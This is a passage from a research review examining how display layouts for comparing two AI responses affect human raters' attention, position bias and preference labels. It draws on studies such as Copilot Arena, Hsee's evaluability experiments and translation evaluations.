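*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing what raters remember about a response they can no longer see. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of responses side by side. After half of these comparisons, a new page showed a single response, with a heading labeling it as the one the rater had selected as better, and asked for a justification. For each rater, four of these pages instead showed the response they had not chosen. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

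Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and those reports came from 11 of the 50 raters. One rater chose a response that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Failing to report a swap is not the same as forgetting the original response. Wu used language models to classify the justifications by which response they drew on, and then checked the results by hand:

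| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit report of the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Content from the response the rater had chosen, which was no longer visible | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content from the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In the first two groups (87 of the 200 cases), raters showed some sign of remembering their original choice. Another nine people who had not reported any swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have doubted their own memory, trusted the page, or not wanted to cause trouble. So the 91% does not measure how much people forgot.

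Many raters may also have had no strong preference to remember. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The responses were at most 500 characters long, or roughly 90 words. Raters could well have more trouble remembering a 900-word response, though longer responses might also differ in more noticeable ways.

Raters saw both responses when they chose, and the swap came afterwards, so the study does not show that people make worse choices when they see one response at a time. No group saw both responses on the justification page, so it is also unclear how much it mattered that one was missing. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation platforms often keep both in view.

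The result suggests that raters may not notice if an interface records their choice as the wrong response. A rater who clicks the wrong button is in much the same position, so a confirmation page that shows only the selected response would probably catch few of these mistakes. The risk may be higher when responses appear one at a time and raters can't go back, because the buttons refer to "the first response" and "the second response" and raters have to remember which was which.

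### Tabbed displays

None of these experiments measured how often people switch tabs or how far they scroll when comparing two AI responses. Plumlee and Ware counted zooms and glances between groups of shapes, Sanchez and Wiley gave each reader a single text, and the responses in OASST-ETC fit on one screen. The likely effects of tabbed and stacked layouts are therefore inferences.

Tabs show one response by default, and unless the interface prevents it, a rater can vote without opening the other. In a one-at-a-time display, the rater at least has to move on to the second response before voting.

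Tabs also make it easy to abandon the first response. A rater who loses interest halfway through can switch to the second, and must then choose to come back to finish the first. The rater may therefore miss a strong final paragraph in the first response despite having opened both tabs.

How long a rater takes to return to a passage depends on whether each tab keeps its scroll position. If it does, the rater can find the two passages once and then switch between them, and each switch takes the same time whether the responses are 200 words long or 2,000. If tabs reopen at the top, the rater has to find the passage again on each visit, which takes longer in longer responses.

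If each tab keeps its scroll position, switching between responses may just fit within the second or two that Plumlee and Ware give as the limit for comparisons involving more than a few features. If the tabs reset, switching will probably take longer than that. But their limit comes from work with shapes, and reading a claim takes longer than recognising a shape, so switching time may matter less to a rater.

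### Stacked displays

On a stacked page, a long first response pushes the second off the first screen, and a rater may not realise it is there. If the voting buttons are below the second response, the rater has to scroll past both to vote, but if the buttons stay fixed at the bottom of the screen, the rater can vote after seeing only the first.

When responses are stacked vertically, a rater who loses interest in the first one still has to scroll past the rest of it, unlike someone using tabs. While scrolling, the rater may notice a heading, table or code block and stop to read it. The rater doesn't have to scroll through the rest of the second response if the voting buttons are already in view, so stopping early may affect that response more.

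The advantage of tabs over stacking should grow with response length. If both responses double in length, so does the distance between matching passages on a stacked page, but switching tabs takes no longer, provided each tab keeps its scroll position. A link that jumps between the stacked responses would reduce this advantage, but only if it returned the rater to the passage they had been reading.

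Parts of both long responses are visible together only at the boundary between them, where the conclusion of the first sits directly above the introduction of the second. Comparing these two parts is rarely useful, and the introduction may look thin beside a conclusion that brings together the points of a whole response.

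## Where does position bias enter in each layout?

Position bias can come from a response's place on the screen, the order in which people read the responses, or the response's label, and these often coincide. In a side-by-side display, people who read from left to right will probably start with the left response, which is often also labeled "A" or "Response 1". If the left response wins more than half of the votes, it's impossible to tell from the votes alone which of the three was responsible.

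The usual precaution is to have the software decide at random which response goes where. Each model then appears in each position about equally often, so no model benefits overall from a favourable place. This works better for some causes than for others:

| Cause | Layouts | Effect of randomising positions |
|---|---|---|
| Place on screen | Side-by-side, stacked | Evens out between models |
| Reading order | All | Evens out if raters follow the layout, but not if they choose by content, such as reading the shorter response first |
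| Label ("A", "Response 1") | Any that names the responses | Evens out if the label belongs to the position, not to the model |
| Default tab | Tabbed | Evens out if the software also randomises which response opens first |
| Which response finishes streaming first | Any that shows text while the models are still writing | None if both stream at once, because a fast model is fast in either position |
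| Stopping early | All | Spreads the loss between models, but raters still judge without the unread text |

Streaming is the clearest example of a bias that randomising position doesn't remove. Raters may start with the faster model's response because more of it has appeared, or they may like quick answers. The site described in *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people compare two AI-written programs, shows neither until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Copilot Arena, the code-completion extension described earlier, also waits for the slower model.

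Copilot Arena's users were less likely to accept either completion the longer they waited for the pair, even though the median wait was only about a second after the team changed how it selected pairs. Long responses take much longer to generate. At 30 words a second, a model needs half a minute to write 900 words, and the rater would spend that time looking at an empty page.

In a tabbed or one-at-a-time display, the second response may finish generating in the background while the rater reads the first, so only the first seems slow. This disadvantage depends on position, so randomising the order evens it out between models.

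### Could looking longer tilt a choice?

Raters in the side-by-side studies gave more attention to the response they chose, possibly because looking at something makes people more likely to choose it. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) formalised this idea as the attentional drift-diffusion model in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. They tracked people's eyes as they chose between two snacks on a screen, and used the model to explain the choices.

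In this model, a person builds up evidence in a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the left item pushes the total up, evidence for the right item pushes it down, and random noise moves it both ways. The person chooses the left item if the total reaches an upper limit first, and the right item if it reaches a lower limit first. Leaving out the noise, the total changes at a rate that depends on where the person is looking:

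Looking left: k(v_L − θv_R)

Looking right: k(θv_L − v_R)

The values of the two items are v_L and v_R, and k sets the overall speed. θ, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of the item the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. A θ of about 0.3 fitted the snack choices best, which means an item counted for about 30% of its value while the person looked at the other one.

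Suppose the left response is worth 3 and the right one 4, with θ at 0.3 and k at 1. The total rises by 1.8 per unit of time while the rater looks left and falls by 3.1 while the rater looks right. If the rater divides the time evenly, the total drifts towards the better response, on the right, but it drifts towards the left one if the rater spends more than about 63% of the time looking there.

A layout could bias choices in this way by drawing attention to one response. For example, a long upper response on a stacked page fills the first screen, so raters at first look only at that response. Under the model, looking longer at a response makes a rater more likely to choose it if its value is positive, but less likely if the response is so bad that its value is negative.

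It is unclear how well the model applies to long responses. Raters have to read a response to judge its value, whereas people recognise a familiar snack at a glance. Longer responses also take longer to read, whatever their quality. In the model, gaze is largely independent of value, but raters may well keep reading a response because they like it.

### A position effect and an unread response

Whatever causes it, a constant advantage for one position can enter the Bradley–Terry model as an extra term:

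P(first wins) = σ(d + β)

Here d is the quality gap, or how much better the first response is than the second on the reward model's scale. It is negative if the second is better. The position effect, β, is positive if raters favour the first response and negative if they favour the second. "First" can mean the left response, the upper one or the one the rater read first, depending on what the team records.

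If one response is better by one point, it wins σ(1), or 73.1%, of comparisons when there is no position effect. With a position effect of β = 0.5, it wins σ(1.5), or 81.8%, of comparisons when it comes first and σ(0.5), or 62.2%, when it comes second. With random order, it wins 72.0% overall, only about one percentage point less than without the bias.

Now suppose that there is no position effect, but 20% of raters judge without reading the second response, and their choice is unrelated to which response is better. The other 80% choose the better response 73.1% of the time, and the 20% choose it half the time:

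0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 50% = 68.5%

Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these votes would give an estimated gap of 0.78 instead of 1, because σ(0.78) is about 68.5%.

| Case, with a true gap of 1 and random order | Better response wins | Inferred gap | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads both, no position effect | 73.1% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Everyone reads both, β = 0.5 | 72.0% | 0.94 | 59.8% |
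| 20% don't read the second response; half of them choose the first and half the second | 68.5% | 0.78 | 50.0% |
| 20% don't read the second response and all of them choose the first | 68.5% | 0.78 | 60.0% |

An even split between positions doesn't prove that raters read both responses. If the non-readers split evenly between the two positions, the first response wins exactly half of all comparisons. A team that tests for position bias will then find none, even though a fifth of its raters ignored one of the responses. The position effect in the second row is much easier to detect, since the first response wins almost 60% of the time, but it damages the labels less.

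A team can correct the second row by comparing the two orders. The better response wins 81.8% of comparisons when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second, or 1.5 and 0.5 on the reward scale. Their midpoint, 1, is the true gap, and half their difference, 0.5, is β. This correction doesn't change the third row, where the better response wins 68.5% in either order. In the fourth row, it gives a position effect of 0.48 and a gap of 0.82, so most of the loss remains.

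The 68.5% figure may be too low, because raters who read only the first response will still pick the better one more than half the time if they choose the first when it seems good and reject it when it seems bad. But the example also assumes that the other 80% read everything, which may make the figure too high.

Raters probably skip more text in long pairs than in short ones, so the inferred quality gaps would shrink most for long responses, and the reward model would learn least about quality from them. If skipping shrank every gap by the same proportion, the reward model would still put responses in the right order.

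### Position shares in comparisons of two responses

*Tracing How Annotators Think* reports no bias towards the first or second response in PreferRead, the cursor-tracking study of side-by-side reading (χ² = 0.29, p = 0.593). The χ² statistic measures how far the counts depart from those expected without a bias, and the p-value means that chance alone would produce a departure at least this large about 59% of the time.

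The team's exclusions left about 2,940 judgements, so the standard error for a share near 50% is 0.5/√2,940, or about 0.9 percentage points. If the test compared the two counts with an even split, a χ² of 0.29 means the counts were √0.29, or 0.54, standard errors from even. One position therefore won about 50.5% of the judgements, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 52.3%. For evenly matched responses, the upper end corresponds to a β of only 0.09.

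Each rater supplied ten judgements, so the true interval is somewhat wider if individual raters have consistent leanings, but the study would still almost certainly have detected a share of 60%. It would not have detected raters who chose without reading if their choices split evenly between the two positions. Because the responses were so short, the result also doesn't rule out a position effect with responses that run over several screens.

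The overall share of votes for the left response can also hide opposite biases among raters. If half of them always favour the left response and half always favour the right, the share is still 50%. Showing each rater the same pair again in reverse order can reveal these biases. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a test for human annotators, with 15 pairs in both orders and a separate bias score for each person.

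*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluation in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped. Human verdicts were more than 90% consistent on average, and people had no particular preference for Option A or Option B. Flipping the options changes both the position and the label of each response, so a rater who always chose "A" would be inconsistent every time.

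This is stronger evidence than an even split, because careless voting makes verdicts less consistent even if it favours neither position. But some guessing could remain. If a fifth of verdicts were independent coin tosses and the rest were always consistent, overall consistency would be 90%. The test also misses raters who read only the opening of each response, since they may reach the same verdict in either order.

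An even split can also come from how researchers prepare the data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred Response B "almost exactly 50% of the time" because the positions were random. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people voted, to show them to AI judges, the human share would be close to 50% however biased the original votes were. The figure is evidence about human position bias only if B was also the second response on the human rater's screen.

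*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which human preferences were less evenly split. Annotators rated two responses individually on several qualities, then said which was better and by how much. For each task, the team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. This result favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 in 36.5%, and neither in the rest. Among tasks with a preference, Response 2 won about 53.3%.

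The final dataset contains 7,118 pairs with a preference, so the standard error is about 0.6 points and chance is unlikely to explain the preference for Response 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, or that annotators may have favoured the response they saw later because it made a fresher impression. In the individual ratings, Response 2 was also more helpful in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Either explanation could account for this difference too, so the ratings don't show which is right.

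Most of Response 2's 5.1-point lead came from slight preferences. It was rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for Response 1, a gap of 3.7 points. Stronger preferences favored Response 2 in 23.1% of tasks and Response 1 in 21.7%. If Response 2 had come from stronger models, it should also have won by a wide margin more often. The pattern fits better with a small position effect that sways close decisions, though the averaging makes this hard to confirm.

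If position accounts for the whole lean, β is about −0.13. With random order and a true gap of 1, this effect would lower the better response's share from 73.1% to 73.0%. But if stronger models appeared second more often, the order was not properly random, and a team could not assume that the effect evens out between models.

Neither Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of Arena's comparison site) nor PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated by people from many countries, seems to have published how often people preferred the response in each position. Anyone could calculate this for Chatbot Arena, because its released votes include each model's position. The same calculation for PRISM would need the order in which each person saw the responses.

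### Search results in two panels

Search researchers used side-by-side comparisons well before chatbots. In *Evaluation by comparing result sets in context*, Thomas and Hawking (2006) built a tool that shows two sets of search results in neighbouring panels and asks the searcher to judge them. They ran four experiments and explored potential biases, but they do not report in the abstract how often searchers preferred the left or right panel.

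*Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010) used the same method with crowd workers. Each panel held ten results, and the software randomised which search system was on which side. One comparison in five was a trap, with results for the right topic on one side and for a completely different topic on the other.

Of 342 workers, 46 (13%) failed a trap, and the researchers discarded all of their answers. The share who weren't paying attention may have been higher, because a careless worker who picks a side at random passes a single trap half the time. If each worker had faced one trap, a 13% failure rate would imply that about 27% were careless. Many faced more than one, so the true share is lower than that. Still, assuming 20% non-readers doesn't seem extreme, at least for poorly paid crowd work like this, which paid 8 cents for five comparisons.

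Trap failures alone can't be used to measure position bias, because they could be spread evenly between left and right. They do identify workers who ignore a panel and choose at random, which a left–right count cannot.

### Stacked code completions

Copilot Arena's stacked code completions had the largest position effect among these measurements. Arena initially reported that 82% of accepted completions were the top one, and the figure in the later paper, *Copilot Arena*, is 86%.

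Randomising which completion goes on top keeps the comparison fair to each model, but an effect of this size makes it much harder to tell the models apart. If the better completion always led by one point, β would have to be about 2.2 for the top completion to win 86% of votes. The better completion would then win only about 60% of votes, compared with 73.1% without position bias. A team that just counted wins would need roughly five times as many votes to be equally sure which model was ahead.

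The same 86% could arise if 72% of users accepted the top completion without comparing and the other 28% had no position bias. The better completion would then win about 56% of votes. The top share alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

Part of the preference for the top completion may come from the keyboard shortcuts. Users accept the top completion with Tab and the bottom one with Shift+Tab, and Tab is also the usual key for accepting a single suggestion in a code editor. Copilot Arena looked at decision times to find out whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median was 6 seconds when users accepted the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one.

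Six seconds is too long for a reflex, as the team points out, but it is easily enough time to read the top completion, decide it is good enough and accept it without looking closely at the other. Each completion could be up to 20 lines long by default, though many were probably shorter.

The team also measured how similar the two completions were by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, presumably because they were looking for small differences. Users who chose the top one showed no such trend. This suggests that many of them did not compare the two closely, so stopping early probably accounts for part of the 86%.

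The position effect also differed between models, according to the earlier analysis:

| Position of the model's completion | Accepted for Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Accepted for Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Bottom | 23.4% | 12.8% |

A single position effect β does not fit these figures. The difference between the models in the bottom position corresponds to 0.73 points on the reward scale. If position added the same amount for every model, Sonnet's acceptance rate in the top position would have been about 92%, but it was 86.7%.

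A possible explanation is that users could reject both completions by continuing to type, which does not count as a vote. When the top completion is poor, many users may do this instead of considering the bottom one. A poor top completion would then reduce the number of votes without necessarily adding losses, while a poor bottom completion loses whenever the user accepts the one above it. Copilot Arena served 4.5 million suggestions and collected only 11,604 votes, so this kind of selection could have been substantial. The team could check by counting how often users rejected both completions for each model in the top position.

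*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) addresses position bias by keeping only votes for the second completion, since users may have accepted the first with little comparison. If 86% of votes went to the first completion, shown on top, this filter would discard all of them, including those from users who compared both and preferred the first. Because the second completion wins every remaining vote, a model could score perfectly by always choosing it, unless researchers shuffle the order again.

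Search results, like code, benefit from being at the top. In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results*, people chose the best result from lists in different orders, and a position near the top influenced their choices more than the content of the snippet did. However, people expect search engines to put the best results first, and they have no such reason to trust the upper response in a comparison interface.

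Copilot Arena's 86% may not carry over to long chat responses on a stacked page. Its users were trying to finish a piece of code, and one choice had an easier keystroke than the other. People who have agreed to compare two responses, and who can choose either with an equally convenient button, would probably look at the lower one more often. But a long first response can push the second off the screen, whereas the lower code completion was usually short and close to the upper one.

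For tabbed and one-at-a-time displays, even the direction of position bias is uncertain. Raters may favour the default tab because they never open the other, or favour the second response because they remember it better. If both happen about equally often, raters will choose the first response close to 50% of the time.

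## Does the layout change which response wins?

Randomising positions evens out a bias towards the left or the top. But a layout might also favour one kind of response, such as the longer or more polished one. Randomising cannot correct that, because the favoured kind keeps its advantage in either position.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Research on consumer choices gives a reason to expect that layout can affect which response wins. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the rest saw only one and believed it was the only one in the shop. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller,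 undamaged dictionary.

Hsee calls seeing both options together joint evaluation and seeing only one separate evaluation. His explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover, while those who saw both could also compare the number of entries.

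A second experiment tested the hypothesis by having another 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written only 10 programs in the required language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw one candidate also rated from 1 to 4 how clear an idea they had of what each number meant. The average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. As predicted, the candidate with more experience got higher offers in joint evaluation, while the one with better grades did in separate evaluation.

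Both reversals were highly significant overall, but in each case only one of the two opposing preferences was clear on its own. With the dictionaries, the preference was clear in joint evaluation (t = 7.11, where t is the difference divided by its standard error) but not in separate evaluation (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). With the programmers, it was clear in separate evaluation (t = 5.50) but not in joint evaluation (t = 1.65). Seeing the options together clearly changed their relative value, but the evidence that it changed which one people preferred is weaker.

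Hsee (1998) tested a case closer to two AI responses. One dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger set. A long response can similarly contain everything useful in a shorter one, plus some further useful points and a few mistakes.

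*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) describes its replication of the 1998 experiments as mostly successful. A SIPS conference abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the effect sizes for 403 participants. In three experiments, the preference for the lesser option in separate evaluation was 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 standard deviations originally, and 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 in the replication. Support for the opposite preference in joint evaluation was weaker.

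Hsee's students answered the same question in every condition, so the difference came from what they saw. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied the question too. People evaluated gambles together or separately, and either chose one to play or set a minimum selling price. Whichever question they answered, people favored high-variance gambles in separate evaluation and low-variance gambles in joint evaluation.

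### From short descriptions to long responses

One-at-a-time display differs from separate evaluation because the rater knows something about both responses before choosing, whereas Hsee's separate groups never saw the other option. The rater reads only the first response with nothing to compare it to, so any effect of the display should be weaker than in these experiments. The effect should be strongest if the rater has forgotten much of the first response or must score it before seeing the second.

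The dictionary and the programmers also came with a short list of attributes, but the rater of a long response has to find them. Length and formatting are visible at a glance, but someone comparing two answers about a refund will notice that one leaves out an exception only after reading about that exception in the other. Omissions are especially hard to judge in a response shown alone, because nothing on the page reveals them.

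A side-by-side display could therefore lead raters to give more weight to completeness if they read far enough. If they stop early, the display may instead favour whatever they can compare without reading, most obviously length. *Misprediction of affective outcomes* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) reports that people who compare options directly overestimate how much happier a difference in quantity, but not in kind, will make them. A rater who sees 900 words next to 600 might likewise overestimate what the extra 300 are worth.

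This matters because chatbot users usually see one response (separate evaluation), while the preference labels used to train the chatbot often come from raters who see two together (joint evaluation). Neither is automatically the better guide. A user may be happy with an answer that omits something important, and a rater who sees both answers is more likely to notice the omission. But the rater may also be influenced by differences the user would never see, such as one answer being 300 words longer than the other.

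### Stories rated alone or next to another

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) came close to changing only the display. Crowd workers read stories of up to 150 words and scored their grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5. Some workers saw only stories by GPT-2, an early language model, and others saw only human-written stories, in a task the team ran on three different days. Another group scored one story of each kind, shown on the same page. For comparison, three English teachers scored the human stories and, a week later, the GPT-2 stories.

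The table shows how far the human stories were ahead, in points on the five-point scale:

| Quality | Crowd workers, separate tasks (range over three days) | Crowd workers, both stories on one page | Teachers, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

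When workers saw both stories on the same page, they rated the human ones clearly higher on everything except grammar. The gap widened mainly because GPT-2 received lower scores, with its relevance falling from 3.44 to 2.70. When workers rated the stories separately, the human ones were already slightly ahead in coherence and relevance on all three days, so showing the stories together increased their lead without changing the winner. In the separate ratings, the winner for likability varied by day.

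The tasks asked identical questions, but a different group of workers did each one. Workers earned $0.35 for a page with two stories and $0.20 for a page with one, so they earned less per story when they saw two. Ratings also varied between days when the task was unchanged, by up to 0.25 points for relevance and 0.36 for likability. The 0.74-point fall in GPT-2's relevance rating is well outside that range, but the 0.43-point fall in its likability rating is only just outside it.

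Showing GPT-2's stories alongside human ones made the average scores more informative but hardly changed agreement between workers. For coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 when workers saw GPT-2's stories alone and 0.04 when they saw them with a human story. For relevance, it fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

The teachers told the two kinds of story apart without seeing them together. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most crowd workers scored only one or two. This fits Hsee's hypothesis, under which a comparison should help most when people have no standard of their own. Layout may therefore matter less for annotators who have judged hundreds of responses than for first-time visitors to a public comparison site.

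### Same rater or same screen?

Putting two responses on one page also means that the same person scores both, which can change the result even if the display itself has no effect on the scores. Suppose response A deserves a 4 and response B a 3, but one rater scores everything a point too low and another a point too high. If the harsh rater scores A and the lenient one scores B, B wins 4 to 3. If either rater scores both, A wins by one point.

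Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much this matters for machine translation. In their "pseudo-side-by-side" method, one rater scores every system's translation of a document but sees only one translation at a time. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They then calculated how often a second study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

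For English to German, the pseudo-side-by-side method roughly doubled this probability compared with assigning translations without restriction. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. All the simulated studies drew on the same stored ratings, so the improvement came entirely from which raters scored which translations, not from any change in how they read them.

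Karpinska and colleagues did not test having the same worker score both stories on separate pages, so some of the effect they found may come from having one worker score both stories rather than from the layout. Similarly, when a team gets steadier rankings after moving to a side-by-side display, some of the change may come from having each rater score both responses, unless raters were already doing so. Riley and colleagues also warn that a steadier ranking may be further from the true one.

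### Which translation wins

In all ten pairs of translation systems that Song and colleagues compared, the same system led whether translators marked errors in one translation at a time or in two side by side. When the translators instead chose the better translation, a different system led in one pair, but its lead was not significant (p = 0.258).

Results for individual passages were much less stable. The two error-marking displays gave the same result, including ties, for 62% of Chinese-to-English passages and 65% of English-to-German ones. Some of the mismatches were ties in only one display, but the reported tie rates imply that the winning translation changed for at least 14% of the Chinese-to-English passages and 17% of the English-to-German ones.

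It is unclear how many passages would have switched if the translators had repeated the task in the same display. The one-at-a-time marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024, so the translators also had more experience by then, which may have affected the results. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time in the one-at-a-time display and 68% of the time in the side-by-side display. But the figure also rose from 27% to 47% for translations that did not appear side by side. Translators may have carried over habits from the side-by-side comparisons, or may have become more consistent for other reasons.

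The display also seems to have changed what translators noticed. For Chinese to English, they marked fewer errors in total when they saw two translations (about 9,800, down from 13,300). Style errors fell by more than half, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Part of this rise came from relabelling, because translators now counted some style and terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when the researchers checked 50 passages, they also found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked the first time.

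The evaluability hypothesis would predict this. An awkward phrase is easy to spot in a single translation, while a fluent mistranslation may go unnoticed until the reader sees another translation with a different meaning. But for English to German, the mix of errors barely changed.

The advantage of the side-by-side display seems to shrink as passages get longer. Song and colleagues split the passages into three groups by length and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each:

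| Languages | Average length in English words | Errors marked one at a time | Errors marked side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 13 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Chinese to English | 28 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Chinese to English | 53 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| English to German | 11 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| English to German | 73 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| English to German | 129 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

These values are imprecise because each group has only 34 to 74 passages. Passages in the longest group also average only 129 words, so the table is not evidence that raters would agree more about 900-word responses if they saw them side by side.

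### When the question changes too

The remaining studies of generated text changed both the display and the question raters answered. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people in a graduate course judge 720 pairs of AI responses. Each person scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5, and in a separate session saw the same responses in pairs and chose one or neither. To compare the two formats, the researchers treated the higher-scored response as the preferred one.

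Agreement between people was almost identical for scores and choices, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40 (kappa is read on the same scale as alpha). But the same person's score and choice gave the same verdict only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the winner was reversed, and in the rest one format gave a winner and the other a tie. Two people using the same format gave the same verdict 54% to 59% of the time, so changing the format altered verdicts about as often as changing the person.

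The pairs people disagreed about also differed between formats. The amount of disagreement over a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other, so a team that drops or rechecks disputed pairs would pick mostly different pairs depending on the format.

The single scores also help explain why people preferred the first response more often (43% of the time) than the second (37%). The first responses had also received more top scores (23% against 16%) when each response was scored on its own, without a first or second position. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the imbalance reflects quality rather than position.

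Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, found a much larger difference in agreement, but the cause is unclear. In the old interface, six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries. The new interface was meant to be easier to read. It let annotators highlight words to find them in both the article and the summaries, and it asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

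The annotators had used the old interface for at least six months but had never used the new one. In the last 100 annotations, kappa recovered to 0.52, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. In written feedback, all of them called the highlighting useful, though one never used it. The study does not report whether different summaries won with the new interface.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, do report who won. They compared chatbots in three pairs. In the first pair, the bots were the same model, but one had to write at least 20 tokens (word pieces) per reply. In the second pair, one model was larger. In the third, one had extra training on conversations. Crowd workers either compared two replies at each turn of a chat, compared two finished conversations, or chatted with a single bot, marking each reply and giving a final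 score. The table shows how often the first bot won when the question was which one people would prefer to talk to:

| First bot and its rival | Two replies, each turn | Two whole conversations | One bot, each turn | One bot, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger or smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| With or without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

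Longer replies had a much bigger advantage when workers saw both bots' text. Smith and colleagues suggest that the difference in length is more obvious side by side. Noise could also explain the result. The researchers calculated win rates for the single-bot methods by comparing scores from separate chats, so differences between workers and conversations would pull these rates towards 50%. But the single-bot methods separated the larger model from the smaller one at least as well as the paired methods did, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

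Comparing whole conversations also involves the most reading, with two transcripts of twelve messages each. In this format, the bot with conversation training won 70% of the time, compared with 93% when workers judged one turn at a time. The 93% is somewhat inflated because it counts the bot that won most turns as the winner of the conversation, but the bot with conversation training also won 82% of individual turns. The longer-winded bot kept its advantage when workers compared whole conversations. Workers who read a finished conversation had not taken part in it, which may have made nonsensical replies less noticeable. Such flaws may also be easier to miss in a longer text, while the length remains obvious.

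### Can raters agree more but choose worse?

Changing the layout can affect how often raters agree, how often they are right, or which response wins, without affecting all three. In the story experiment, the winning margin grew while agreement stayed flat. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, many individual verdicts changed while overall agreement stayed the same. None of these studies had a known correct answer for each comparison. Karpinska and colleagues came closest by assuming that human stories should beat GPT-2's, and the teachers' scores support that assumption.

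Raters can agree because they all use the same shortcut, so higher agreement does not necessarily mean better labels. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding by Clark and colleagues (2021) that crowd workers tend to judge such text by its form rather than its content. If a layout makes form easier to compare, more raters may judge by form.

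Suppose a rater who judges the content picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of other raters. Suppose another rater always picks the longer response as a shortcut, and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs.

| Chance that a rater uses the shortcut | Two raters agree | Raters pick the better response | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 65% | 77% |
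| 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

As more raters use the shortcut, agreement rises and accuracy falls. A reward model trained on these labels would fit them more easily, because length predicts them well, and would learn to favour longer responses. But if the longer response were better in 80% of pairs, relying on length would raise both agreement and accuracy, and agreement alone would not be enough to distinguish this case from the one in the table.

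## How have published preference datasets displayed responses?

Developers who publish preference data tend to describe their raters and instructions at length and show the layout only in a screenshot. But seven projects from 2020 to 2025 give enough detail to compare how they displayed responses.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters compared two short summaries of a text, such as a Reddit post. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), raters compared answers that a model had written after searching the web, each with its references. InstructGPT (2022) used a two-stage interface. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at every turn.

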